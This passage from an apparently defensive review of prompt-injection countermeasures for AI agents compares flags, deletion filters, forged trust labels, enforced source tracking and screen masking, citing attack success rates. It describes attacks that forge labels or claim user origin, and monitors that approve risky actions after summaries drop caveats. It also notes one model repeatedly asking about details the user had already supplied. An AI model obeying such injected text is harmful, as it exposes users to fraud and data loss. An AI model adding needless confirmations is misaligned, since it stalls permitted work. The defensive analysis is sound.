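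Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from such advice. Six models told to check conflicting results with further tool calls repeated false search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%, and false output from a calculator-like tool 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%. Their accuracy with correct results hardly changed. Telling them to compare results with their existing knowledge worked slightly better on searches but lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

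A developer who isn't sure of the detector's recall on current attacks should probably leave the recall figure out of the explanation, because an inflated figure would encourage the agent to over-trust unlabeled inputs.

### Removing suspicious text

If the system silently deletes email 2, the agent sees no flag and has no reason to think that email 4 passed a check. In the earlier illustration, where 30% of attacks succeeded without flags, deletion with 70% recall lowers the overall success rate to 9%, compared with 15.5% for flags. With 10% recall, the rates are 27% for deletion and 36.5% for flags. On these assumptions, deletion works better than flags at any recall, because it stops every attack it catches and doesn't make missed attacks more likely to succeed.

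Deletion also removes harmless text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system would delete 98 of the 9,800 harmless emails in the example, whereas a flag would leave them readable. Deleting single passages instead of whole emails preserves more text, but *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reports that a filter of this kind removed 7% of the clean text and models still followed 22% of the planted instructions. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a filter that also removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. This blocks a common fraud but would also remove a real supplier's notice that it has changed banks.

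Results for deletion depend heavily on the attacker. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a filter for tool results missed only 0.47% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and never flagged a harmless result. In *MetaPI*, where attacks adapted, more than two-thirds as many attacks succeeded with PromptArmor as with no defense. The filters and benchmarks differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Mavali and colleagues identify a weakness in PromptArmor, which rewrites text only if its detector fires, so any attack it misses reaches the agent unchanged. Rewriting everything would require more processing but could remove attacks the detector misses.

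A visible notice such as "one message removed" is itself a flag, because the agent can infer that the other emails passed. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) makes a related point about blocked actions. An agent that asks for a protected file and is told "permission denied" learns that the file exists without reading it. If a notice raised email 4's success rate as much as a flag does in the illustration, deletion with 10% recall would leave that rate at 36% overall, hardly better than with flags.

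*SPILLWAY* puts a marker or placeholder where it removed text, while *CausalArmor* (2026) tells its filter to return only the cleaned text with no explanation. A system could instead show a notice of the removal to the user and keep it out of the model's context. The user would know to look for the supplier's question, but may then over-trust the rest of the summary, as headline readers might. A system could also give the model the same general notice with every inbox, whether or not anything is missing, so that the notice gives no information about this one.

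### Labels that attackers can write

Verification labels, channel marks and explanations all reach the model as text, so attackers can try to fake them. For example, email 4 could contain its own "Checked" label. Random delimiters make it hard to fake the boundary of an email, but they don't stop an attacker from lying inside the email about where it came from.

Han added one line to the attack that made it seem to come from the local user. In Claude Code, even with the strong "untrusted" label in place, the model complied with the attack in 52% of runs, up from 13%. In Hermes, another agent program, the rate rose from 34% to 52%. It did not change significantly in OpenClaw, so the effect depends on the software around the model. The strong label still usually did at least as well as the weak one, and did much better in OpenClaw.

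A forged label may add little when a model already believes plain statements. In Kwon's tests, a false note about someone's clearance worked equally well whether or not it was attributed to an official system of record, because the models already granted every request that the false clearance would allow. Forgery matters more with careful agents, which are also the most likely to rely on labels.

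A written label is a claim about the text, and the model can't verify it. Proof has to come from something the sender can't forge, such as a signature that ordinary software checks or the system's own record of where each item came from.

### Enforcing trust outside the model

In the fifth design, the system stores each item's source as data and checks it before the agent acts. Chinaei ranks sources in five levels, from descriptions supplied by tools at the bottom to the developer's instructions at the top. Anything that draws on several sources gets the lowest level among them:

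trust(x) = min(trust of each source of x)

A message that combines the user's request with an address from email 4 therefore has email 4's low trust level, and the system can refuse to send it or ask the user first. The system can do this whether or not email 4 was flagged, and regardless of what the model inferred from a missing flag.

Keeping the status as data also protects it when one model summarizes text for another. Hu replaced a poor summarizer with one that kept the "unverified" wording 98% of the time, up from 59%. Two monitors reading the new summaries still approved 48% and 43% of the risky actions, compared with at most 4% when they read the original marked note. The new summaries often stated the authorization first and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as a separate field that the monitor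 reads directly, but did not build a system that does this.

Motwani built an enforced version of the labels for the office assistant described earlier, in which an untrusted memory could not start a payment or send data unless the user confirmed it. With labels alone, the attack success rate had been 67% for Llama 4 Maverick and 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra. With enforcement, no planted item succeeded against five of the six models. Against Llama, 4.7% succeeded, all because a simulated user approved a bad request. That user approved one bad request in ten, and the rate rose to 15.3% with a user who approved half of them. Real people might well become careless after seeing many such prompts.

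With enforcement and no attack, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% with no defense. Each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's bank account, required one exchange with the user, after which the system treated it as the user's own statement. The most careful models completed more requests unaided with enforcement than with labels alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, completed only 70% with labels alone, largely because it kept asking about details the user had already supplied.

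Stricter separation reduces task performance more. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request before it sees any tool results, and a second model without tools reads those results. No attack succeeded against it in the *MetaPI* tests, but its score on the personal-assistant tasks fell from 82.5% to 33.7%, and it completed no command-line tasks. Many runs never reached the planted text, so the lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

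Enforcement also doesn't protect against an email that only contains false information, such as the wrong meeting time, because repeating it in a summary isn't a forbidden action.

### A screen that starts out masked

Enforcement is harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a single screenshot can mix a mail program's buttons with an attacker's message. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) solves this by hiding the whole screen at first. Fixed rules then reveal the parts that outsiders can't influence, such as menus and toolbars. The model that plans and clicks sees only those parts and isn't allowed to click on anything still hidden.

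A second model sees the whole screen but has no tools. It can extract a value of a set type, such as a date or an email address, which the planning model receives as a sealed variable. Before using the value in an action, the system must confirm it against something the attacker can't change, such as the user's contact book. The attacker's text can make this check fail, but it can't make the system accept a value that doesn't match.

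Masking the screen by default keeps unlabeled content hidden. When a system instead hides only what it recognizes as untrusted, anything it overlooks stays visible and looks trustworthy. Seip and colleagues compared the two approaches on 115 web pages. Hiding only text recognized as untrusted left 37% or 44% of the free text from outsiders visible, depending on which model wrote the rules. Masking by default left none of it visible, but also hid 56% or 77% of the trusted elements.

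No attack succeeded against the masked agent in any test, while up to 46% succeeded against an ordinary one. But the masked agent did much worse at ordinary work. On 36 desktop tasks without attacks, it completed 31% or 39%, depending on the model, compared with 58% for the ordinary agent. On 99 web tasks, it completed about half, compared with more than 90%. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching.

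Some jobs don't fit the design. The agent can't buy a laptop that meets a condition if the only way to check the condition is to read the seller's description. Summarizing five emails would also be difficult, because the second model isn't allowed to return free text.

Whether these labeling designs are worthwhile depends partly on how well the best models resist attacks without them. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder cases on Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and finished every task, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails. Ten cases are too few to rule out occasional failures, which matter when payments are large.

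### Should systems drop partial flags altogether?

If flags can make missed attacks more effective, removing them would avoid that harm but also lose the warning effect. Removal therefore helps only when recall is below the break-even point, which nobody has measured in agents.

The warning effect varies a lot. Han's strong label, which applied to the whole channel, lowered compliance by 56 to 61 percentage points, while the "Low" reliability label in the search tests lowered belief by about 5. A label that barely changes how models respond offers little protection, though it probably won't cause much over-trust either.

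A developer can also hide the flags from the model and still use what the detector found. The system could silently delete the suspicious text, or it could require the user's approval for every payment and outgoing message once the detector flags something. With the second option, a flag on email 2 also protects the user against email 4, because the stricter rule covers the whole inbox. After a false alarm, the user would have to confirm a few extra actions but wouldn't lose an email.

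### Matching the design to the detector and the stakes

For payments, private data and anything hard to undo, the system should enforce trust outside the model even if the detector is excellent, because an attacker who can keep trying needs it to miss only once. For most office work, requiring confirmation of particular actions, as in Motwani's design, seems the sensible starting point, since it made far fewer tasks fail than masking the screen did. Masking makes more sense when the agent has wide access to a computer and the user can accept that many tasks will fail.

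For low-stakes work such as summaries and drafts, the choice depends more on the detector. If it catches most current attacks in the kind of text the agent reads, adding flags to channel marking is reasonable, and the user can keep harmless emails that the detector wrongly suspects. A cautious threshold is 50% recall. At that level, flags would break even if they raised the success rate of unflagged attacks as much as they lowered that of flagged ones, and both of the original headline studies found a smaller spillover than that.

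If the detector's recall is lower or unknown, emphatic channel marks without visible flags are safer. The detector can still remove crude attacks, as long as it rarely deletes harmless text. "Checked" labels are a poor choice here because they would make most of the attacks look safe.

When a detector is accurate on what it can read but often encounters scanned images or unusual files, those items need a "Not scanned" label. The phone bill in email 5 would then be labeled accurately, and the agent could ask the user to open it.
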